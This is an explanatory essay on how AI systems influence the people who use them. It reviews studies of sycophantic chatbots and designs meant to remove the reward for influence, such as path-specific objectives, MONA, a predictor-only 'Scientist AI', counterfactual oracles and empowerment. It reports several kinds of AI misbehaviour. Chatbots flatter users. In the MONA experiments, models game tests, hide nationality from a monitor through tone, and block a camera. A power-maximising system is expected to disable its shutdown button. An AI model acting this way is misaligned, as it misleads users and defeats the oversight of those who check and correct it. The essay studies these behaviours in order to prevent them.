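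The friendly versions didn't make people feel better in general. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being before and after the month. The difference in emotional health between the friendly and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and they found no significant difference in social health. The friendly versions therefore didn't noticeably harm the average user, but their appeal and people's attachment to them weren't evidence that they helped. Kirk and colleagues also estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one additional person will come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

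Acting on a chatbot's advice is not good evidence of benefit either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), another study from the Institute, 2,302 people had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. One conversation may be too little to improve someone's well-being, so the result doesn't rule out benefits from longer use.

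### Flattering advice

People also seem to like advice that makes them behave worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people who answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than the people did. In a set of disputes where readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

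Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side were 1.04 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

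The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery, because some of the gap could come from the other chatbot's criticism. Nobody checked who was at fault in these conflicts, and some people may have been right not to apologise. The experiment's measure is closer to the norm that people should make up after a quarrel than to the user's own welfare.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) measured how chatbots affected the rest of people's lives. The study split 1,364 Americans between a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and none at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social contact than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20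 standard deviations). They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no different.

In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to keep using the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

In these trials, people's reactions were a poor guide to how much they benefited. There is much less evidence that following those reactions left people worse off, because the measured losses are small and no trial lasted much more than a month.

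### From a survey question to a ranking

How could a company aim at something better than clicks? For a video service, one design would work like this:

1. The service asks a sample of viewers, a day after they watched a video, whether it was worth their time. It scores the answers from −1 for a clear no to 1 for a clear yes.
2. It trains a model to predict these answers from viewing records, because most viewers never fill in surveys.
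3. It runs trials in which some viewers get more of the videos that score well, and asks them months later how their lives are going. It then adjusts the predictions so that they estimate long-term value.
4. It multiplies each video's predicted value by the chance that the viewer will watch it, and puts the highest results at the top.

In 2021, YouTube described something close to the first two steps. It asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

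The table shows how the ranking might work, with made-up numbers.

| Video | Chance of watching | Predicted survey answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious political rant | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Long documentary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| "Learn the piano in ten minutes" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

A service that ranked by the chance of watching would put the rant first. The new ranking puts it last, which is an improvement. But if the piano video teaches nothing and only makes people feel they have learned something, the new ranking still puts it first, because the service rewards whatever makes viewers say their time was well spent. What viewers say is a better proxy than the chance of watching, but Goodhart's law still applies to it.

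The trials in the third step should catch the piano video, but long-term effects are hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 390 people in each group. For a difference of 0.05 it needs about 6,300, because halving the difference quadruples the number required. A large service could run a trial that size to compare two versions of its feed, but could hardly do so for every video.

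Milli and colleagues tried a simple version of this design by re-ranking each user's twenty or so tweets according to whether the user wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, apparently because people didn't mind them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents without becoming more one-sided. This tie-break added a norm about political debate to users' stated preferences. Because the rankings had so few tweets to choose from, the experiment can't show what either would do across a whole platform.

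A chatbot developer could use the same design by training on predictions of what users will say weeks later. The choice of question would matter a lot, because Kirk and colleagues' participants liked the friendly chatbots less over time but became more attached to them. Asking "How much did you enjoy it?" after a month would correct for much of the early enthusiasm, but asking "Would you miss it?" would reward the chatbot for making people attached.

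A system might also learn to change people's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the flattering chatbot made ordinary conversation less satisfying by raising people's expectations of being understood. A system rewarded for satisfaction could do the reverse and teach people to expect less from their friends, so that they report being happier with a social life that is no better.

Defenders of welfare can reply that every objective is a proxy and that some are harder to game than others. They can also keep some measures out of training and use them only to compare finished versions, as Kirk and colleagues did. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that measuring a chatbot's effect on people takes randomised trials with real people, because automated tests can detect a persuasive argument in its output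 but not the argument's effect on a reader. Choosing between versions this way still somewhat favours those that game the measure, but far less than training on it millions of times would.

### Paternalism

Stray and colleagues describe a difficult case. Suppose a service can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research indicates that diet videos are bad for people with that condition. If the person asks for diet videos, is the service allowed to refuse, and is it obliged to?

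Someone who cares only about welfare would refuse a request if the evidence was strong enough. A defender of considered values would rather ask the person at a calmer moment, as Alice's assistant could when she first told it to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. This makes the refusal her own decision. This approach stops working when she cancels the instruction, because the assistant then has to judge whether she has changed her mind or given in to temptation.

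The objection to paternalism is strongest when a system refuses what someone has asked for. It is weaker when a system chooses what to show unasked, because a feed has to show something first, and ranking by clicks is also a choice made on the user's behalf. The size of the harm matters too. A drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction would hardly justify taking away a conversational style that most people prefer, but it might justify making a neutral style the default and letting people switch.

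It also matters who decides what counts as good. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results probably reflect American social norms, and people elsewhere may disagree about when to apologise. Stray and colleagues want users, creators and others affected by a system to have a say in its values. That would make the choice fairer, but some users would still have a system that pursues goals they don't consider good.

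### The need for more intimate data

A system can predict clicks from a log of earlier clicks. To predict whether something will be good for a person, it may need to know about their health, moods, debts and marriage, whether they disclose these things or it infers them. Stray and colleagues note that this creates a conflict, because a platform that respects privacy shouldn't try to infer that a user has a particular disease, even though an early warning might help them.

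Experiments give some idea of how much personal information a well-meaning system might use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot over five days. Participants first completed a survey, which typically took 26 minutes, about their personality, life events, habits and personal circumstances. For one group, another model turned the answers into a written profile that the chatbot used to tailor its advice.

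It isn't clear that giving a chatbot so much information about people makes them better off. Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported higher well-being weeks later if their chatbot had their personal details, and were also more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%). But in Kirk and colleagues' longer trial, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made no difference to well-being. Akbulut and colleagues found that changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they thought it was came more from repeated use than from personalisation.

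Some versions of the position need less data than others. A company can measure well-being among consenting volunteers, choose the version of its product that does best on average, and never estimate the well-being of any other user. But it could not then protect the particular person whom diet videos harm. Role norms also need less data, since a chatbot can refuse to flatter anyone without finding out who is vulnerable. Coherent extrapolated volition needs the most, because almost any fact about a person might affect what they would want on reflection.

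### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

The largest chatbot developers now say publicly that they don't want to maximise engagement. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to flatter people or to optimise for engagement or reliance. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend who improves their lives, not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so someone who asks for code needn't be taught how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while helping them find other sources of support. The constitution thus combines concern for welfare with a test of considered values, and draws on what people have long understood about being good for one another.

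OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, relies more on norms for an assistant. It includes a rule against sycophancy, and in October 2025 OpenAI added a section on supporting users' ties to other people and discouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said it cared less about how much time people spent using ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether they come back, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment also made people more inclined to come back.

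These documents describe what the companies want, but training can still reward something else. OpenAI published its rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before it released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for flattering users.

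## The case for removing the reward for influence

A written rule against flattery does little good if training rewards flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Some researchers would therefore let AI systems understand people, but design training so that a system gets no reward for changing them.

Removing the reward for influence would spare designers from deciding which changes in people are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a person's political beliefs as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. They want a news service to have no incentive to push opinions in any direction, rather than a reward for encouraging the right ones.

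### Finding the incentive on a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows how a system's decisions lead to its reward. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for anything else that matters, and arrows run from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out which things a system could gain from observing and which it could gain from controlling.

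In the diagram for a news service, the recommendation is the square, the reader's opinions are a circle and the click is the diamond. One arrow runs from the recommendation to the click, because people click on articles that interest them. Another runs from the recommendation to the reader's opinions, because reading can change people's minds, and a third runs from those opinions to the click, because opinions affect which articles interest people. The service can therefore earn clicks by choosing articles that suit the reader, or by changing the reader's opinions so that the articles it recommends interest them more.

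A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if being able to set that thing independently would change the best score the system could get. This incentive can exist only when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. If either arrow on the path through the reader's opinions were missing, the service would gain nothing by changing those opinions.

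Designers can't stop articles from affecting people's opinions, but they can calculate the reward as if articles had no such effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call this hiding an incentive in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). Removing the incentive would mean changing the real situation, for example by preventing the system from affecting people at all.

The method depends on drawing the right diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that fit the same statistics equally well, but only one of each pair shows the true incentives. It can also be unclear what the circles should represent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a person's preferences are hard to separate cleanly from their beliefs.

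### Scoring an article as if opinions had developed without it

Suppose a service recommends one article a day for two days to a reader with moderate views. It can choose a calm report, which a moderate clicks on with probability 0.5, or a partisan rant, which a moderate clicks on with probability 0.4. If the service recommends the rant on the first day, the reader becomes a partisan overnight. A partisan clicks on rants with probability 0.9 and on reports with probability 0.2. On the second day, the service recommends whichever article the reader is more likely to click on.

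| First article | Day 1 | Day 2, actual opinions | Ordinary score | Day 2, opinions without the rant | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Partisan rant | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The rant gets the higher ordinary score because the service loses a few clicks on the first day but gains many more on the second. The path-specific score leaves out that gain. It is the number of clicks the service would get if it recommended the rant but the reader's opinions developed as they would have without it. The reader would still be a moderate on the second day, so the rant would bring no extra clicks to offset those lost on the first, and the service chooses the report.

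Let a be the action, Z(a) the opinions that result from it, and U the total reward. Ordinary training selects the action that maximises U(a, Z(a)). The path-specific objective is U(a, Z(ā)), where ā is a default action that the designers choose. Since Z(ā) doesn't depend on a, the system can't raise its score by changing Z.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate Z(ā). The most principled is to simulate how the person would develop under a default policy the designers trust. If that is too hard, designers can use a rule for how opinions usually drift, or assume opinions won't change.

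The path-specific objective differs from a penalty for changing people, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues applied to their simulated recommender. A service that loses points whenever its readers' opinions change has an incentive to hide news that might change their minds. Under the path-specific objective, it has no incentive either to change their minds or to prevent them from changing.

That indifference has drawbacks. In one of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but the agent would have to push someone into a river to take it. An ordinary agent pushes them in, while a path-specific agent goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way, and its reward gives it no incentive to help them out of the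 river. Similarly, the news service would not turn anyone into a partisan for the sake of later clicks, but it would still serve rants to someone who had become one.

The design also costs money. In the worked example, a service that chooses the report gets nearly a quarter fewer clicks than it could have had, so a company that earns its money from clicks has a reason not to adopt the design.

### Influence without an incentive

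Removing the reward for changing people doesn't guarantee that the system will leave them unchanged. Suppose the moderate reader clicks on the rant with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The rant's path-specific score is then 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the report's is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The service recommends the rant because the reader likes it today, and the reader becomes a partisan as a side effect. This objective still creates an influence incentive by Carroll, Foote and colleagues' definition, which includes side effects.

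Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge this problem, and give the similar example of a user who is most interested in content that would also radicalise them. They say their method is safe only for things that are "stable", meaning that a system that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to harm them. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives any amount of clumsy handling. People's political beliefs may be stable in this way, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but nobody knows how to prove it.

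The paper's own experiment simulated an unstable case, with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever topics the recommender showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

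A system can also learn to manipulate people without being rewarded for it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that language models seem to pick up manipulative behaviour from the human text they imitate. They conclude that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, though they expect incentives to cause a good deal of it. Changing the reward would not remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned from text.

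### The model behind the counterfactual

The path-specific score depends on a situation that never happens, in which someone sees the rant and reacts as they normally would, except that they keep the opinions they would have had without it. A service can't recreate this by showing the rant to only one of two groups of readers, because the other group would also miss the rant's other effects, such as making people visit the site more often. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't generally identify path-specific effects. Designers have to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

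A simulation of how someone's opinions would have developed is quite an intimate human model. To avoid any incentive to change a reader's politics, the service may have to infer their current politics and forecast how they will change. This protects people from manipulation but takes away some of their privacy. Assuming that opinions stay as they are now requires less forecasting, but the service still has to estimate them.

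A wrong forecast doesn't bring the incentive back, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the action the service is considering. Suppose the simulation wrongly predicts that the moderate reader in the original example will become a partisan by the second day whatever the service does. The report then scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and the rant 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the service still gains nothing by converting anyone. The wrong forecast will, however, make the service worse at planning.

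Leaving something off the list of delicate things is a more serious mistake, because the system keeps any incentive to change whatever the designers left out. In the recommender experiment, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' tastes as delicate but let the recommender build up their loyalty, on the grounds that a good service deserves loyal users. That choice would be much harder to defend for a companion chatbot, which could earn reward through users' attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that people grew attached to friendly chatbots without becoming any happier. The method spares designers from deciding what people should think, but they must still decide which parts of a person a system may have an incentive to change, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a complicated ethical decision.

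### Rewarding each step on its foreseen merit

Another way to stop a system from profiting later by changing people now is to reward only its next step. As the clickbait example showed, a short horizon can also encourage influence whose costs come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, try to get the benefit of a short horizon without its blindness to the future. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of:

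immediate reward + approval

In MONA, the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later. An ordinary system learns to plan ahead from what happens after it acts, whereas a MONA system learns only planning that its overseer can recognise as good. A causal influence diagram of MONA has no path from the current action through later events to the reward for that action.

In the version of the news example where a moderate clicks on the rant with probability 0.6, a purely myopic service would recommend the rant. An overseer who foresaw its effect on the reader could give it an approval of −0.3, lowering its total to 0.3, below the report's 0.5. MONA can therefore prevent side effects that the path-specific objective ignores. But the overseer has to foresee those effects and decide that they are bad, the sort of judgement Farquhar, Carey and Everitt hoped to avoid.

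Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a system could cheat by using one step to prepare for another. None of the tasks involved changing a person's mind, so the results are only indirect evidence about influence.

In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even overly simple ones, and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

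The second task has more to do with privacy. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then use only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The ordinary model learned to convey it through tone instead. It wrote that a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and they were about as accurate as they could be without it.

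In the third task, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as the designers intended.

The method works only if approval comes from judging the plan rather than observing its results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The hidden signals returned because summaries that revealed nationality led to better decisions. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and for any other design that trains on how people are doing months later. Such measures catch harms that nobody foresaw, but they also reward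 any method that produces a good score, including methods the designers didn't anticipate.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give flattery as their example. Williams and colleagues' chatbots needed only one or two turns of conversation to win approval in harmful ways. A shorter horizon won't help if the person giving approval is the user who wants to hear the flattery. A system with a separate overseer still has an incentive to make its actions look better to that overseer than they are.

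The method also limits how capable a system can become. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move beforehand, so a program trained with MONA might never have learned to play it. This seems a smaller loss for a news service than for a system that does science, because an editor can usually foresee why a good recommendation is good.

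Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend training today's systems this way. They think developers should improve their monitoring first, because developers can still catch current systems cheating and correct the reward. That advice is less convincing for influence on people, which developers may not notice. The chatbot that mistreated only the most gullible 2% of its users looked normal on standard tests.

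### Predictors that only answer questions

A more radical proposal is to build a system that predicts but never acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed such a system under the name Scientist AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are developing it at LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. The idea is that a system can understand the world, people included, without preferring that it turn out one way or another. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in detail:

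1. Developers rewrite the training text so that it separates facts from what people have said. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source claimed this on a certain date. The system then treats people's claims, goals and flattery as behaviour to explain, not as something to copy.
2. They train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed set of data. The effects of its answers never feed back into its training, and developers may not choose between versions by looking at those effects.
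3. A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The rule in the second step would have prohibited the A/B tests that led OpenAI to release its flattering model, because the company used them to choose a version based on how users reacted to it.

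Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose released answers would raise the odds of the specified harm too far. They group together predictors that make about the same amount of error. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share, the chance is at most C × R. For example, if no more than one predictor in a million is dangerous in any group before training, and training multiplies that share by no more than 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

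The proof is simple if we accept that C and R are small, but nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards harmful results. They argue that R should be small because a serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and few predictors would make exactly those mistakes. The argument about R applies better to an elaborate plot than to ordinary manipulation. A single bad answer can harm a vulnerable person without any coordination, and the proof has little bearing on such cases.

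Their paper also gives an example that shows a limit of the training rule. Suppose forecasts can nudge some quantity up or down, in a world that is symmetric around 0. A predictor that satisfies a strict version of the rule can't steer the quantity towards +5, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. But it can still pull the quantity towards 0 from both sides. If the quantity were people's political views, the rule would stop the predictor from pushing everyone to the right but not from pushing everyone to the centre.

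Much of the design is unfinished. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the training text must achieve, but don't provide a method for doing it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

Even a finished predictor could help people manipulate others. An advertiser could ask which of ten messages a particular customer is most likely to respond to, and an honest predictor would answer correctly. Bengio and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover misuse, or larger systems that use the predictor to choose actions. Their design doesn't give privacy special protection either. They list people's thoughts and intentions among the things that nobody can observe directly but whose probability the predictor can estimate. It would withhold such estimates only if its designers had included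 loss of privacy among the harms it checks for.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

A predictor that never acts still affects the world when people read its answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle (a system that only answers questions) how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer. If the oracle says 0.1, they lose interest and the chance is 0.1; if it says 0.9, they invest and the chance becomes 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also be accurate, but the outcome would be unstable. By choosing among these accurate answers, the oracle helps decide what happens to the company. A system trained to predict accurately what follows its answers could learn to give the answer that leads to the most predictable outcome.

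The best-known remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rorke describe in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Every so often, a random event erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and only those occasions count towards its training. The oracle therefore learns to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle gains no reward by influencing the people who read its answer.

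Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been, plus 0.6 times the forecast. If a company would earn 100 when nobody saw a forecast, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would do best to announce 175, because 70 + 0.6 × 175 = 175. The counterfactual oracle would announce 100. If people then read that forecast, the company would earn 70 + 60 = 130, so the forecast would be too low.

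For some questions, this kind of error is desirable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. A forecast of how many people a flood would kill if nobody heeded the warning is useful because people can then act to prevent those deaths.

Heitzig thinks, though, that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world for the founder. It assumes that nobody reads it, which is false once she has, and she wants to know what will happen now. The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI included counterfactual questions among its safeguards. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor take the effects of its published answer into account. When several answers would each come true if published, a separate program chooses between them by rules such as preferring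 the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The chosen answer still influences the founder, but people can inspect and dispute the rules used to choose it.

Heitzig would take away the choice by having the oracle report a range. In simple cases, the range starts at what would happen if the oracle gave no answer. It extends to what would happen if people heard that number, and this step repeats with each new number until the numbers settle. Suppose the founder's chance would be 0.3 without any answer. Announcing 0.3 would discourage investors and lower the chance, announcing the lower number would lower it further, and the process would end at 0.1. The oracle would report 0.1 to 0.3.

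This range leaves out 0.9, although that answer would also come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer, but here the range would run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the founder would learn very little from it. The designers would have to decide in advance which rule the oracle follows, and their decision could affect whether her investors stay. But the oracle would have no choice left that it could use to steer the outcome.

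## The case for protecting people's ability to choose

All the goals considered so far require someone to work out what people want, what is good for them, or which parts of them a system should leave alone. A system might avoid much of this by protecting people's ability to pursue whatever they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone trying to walk down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could guess where they are going and carry them there, or it could move the objects and let them walk. Moving the objects helps them wherever they want to go and leaves that decision to them.

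A robot that doesn't guess people's wishes can't get them wrong and has less reason to collect personal information, but it still needs a way to measure how much people are able to do.

### Measuring control in bits

The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the information that a person's actions carry about what happens later:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

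Here A is the person's actions and S is the later state of the world. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about that state before learning what the person did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

Suppose a person has eight switches that each open a different door. An observer who has no idea which switch they will press faces eight equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Learning which switch they pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the person's empowerment is 3 bits. If a robot blocks four of the doors, their empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

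Unreliable switches can reduce empowerment as much as blocked doors. If each switch opens either its own door or the next one at random, all eight doors can still open, but knowing which switch the person used leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which door will open. Empowerment is then 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If the doors open at random whatever the person does, empowerment is 0.

Klyubin and colleagues based their measure on the pattern of actions that would maximize this number, even if the person would never act that way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", which depends on how the person behaves. Someone who always presses the same switch has 3 bits of empowerment by the original definition but no effective empowerment.

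### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid, where a simulated person tried to reach a goal but couldn't move the heavy blocks in the way. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table shows the results when the person started in the centre with a block on every side.

| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
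|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

An assistant that guessed the person's goal wrongly sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence of its mistake. The empowering assistant never got stuck this way, but it was slower, and inferring the goal worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

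Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A computer copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that was also rewarded for keeping the craft controllable. That reward was only a rough stand-in for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final positions varied after random actions. The second copilot steadied the craft, though players said it took away some of their control over sideways movement. When the researchers gave the extra reward too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept people from landing.

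Myers and colleagues developed a method for more complicated settings that learns to estimate how much a person's current action changes the future. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with an assistant using this method, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one using Du and colleagues' method. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward on average. The proof assumes that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, and that everything can happen eventually. Real people's goals aren't spread evenly, and because the guarantee is only an average over goals, the assistant could still fail someone with an unusual goal.

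*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which often begin well and then write something the programmer didn't want. The researchers trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. They had a language model estimate the probability of each continuation in a collection of existing programs, and kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the combined probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.92 and then 0.46. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

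In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The untrained assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long, so some programmers may simply have preferred shorter ones. But in tests with a simulated programmer, this assistant also led to more correct programs than assistants restricted to very short suggestions.

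This assistant doesn't model the programmer's goals, but it does model what they will type. Ellis and colleagues suggest that other assistants could go further and automatically take any action the person would predictably have taken. That seems risky outside programming, because a predictable choice can still be important. Alice orders fast food most evenings, so an assistant could predict the order and place it for her, but she would lose the chance to change her mind.

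### More options are not always better

Myers and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. A couple who have a child can no longer travel as freely, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children so that they can keep their holiday options open. People often use their freedom to commit themselves to something, which reduces their empowerment. When Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, she is giving up an option, and an assistant that only maximised her options would have a reason to say no.

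Too many options can also make it harder to get any particular one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to allow for this by counting the goals a person could achieve in practice. For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is then:

W = log₂ (sum of V² over all possible goals)

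Someone who could be sure of achieving any of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, as before. Squaring V gives more weight to goals the person can reliably achieve. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, gives a 50% chance of achieving any one of the four, which is log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

Now suppose the person makes more mistakes as the menu grows. Using Heitzig and Potham's model of human error with one made-up level of skill gives these figures:

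| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one they want | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

A system that maximised this person's power would offer about six options. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation before acting, since people give wrong commands by accident. In one simple case with a 10% error rate, it would ask twice and then obey.

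This is a good reply to the worry about overwhelming people, but it doesn't help the couple or Alice, because the system still treats every possible goal as equally worth keeping open. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, which would let an assistant support a commitment once it was confident the person wanted it, though the assistant would then need to learn what people want after all.

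A system that maximises people's power might also resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to leave its pause button working in most cases but often to disable a button that would destroy it, since a destroyed system can't help anyone. If its estimate of its own helpfulness were high enough, it might disable the pause button too. It would count the loss of that option as small compared with everything else it could do for a person, but the option matters most when the system's estimate is wrong.

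### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI assistant that gives its user more options can leave other people with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few available meeting rooms. The manager gains flexibility, but other staff find it harder to meet. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't know about the other staff or intend to harm them.

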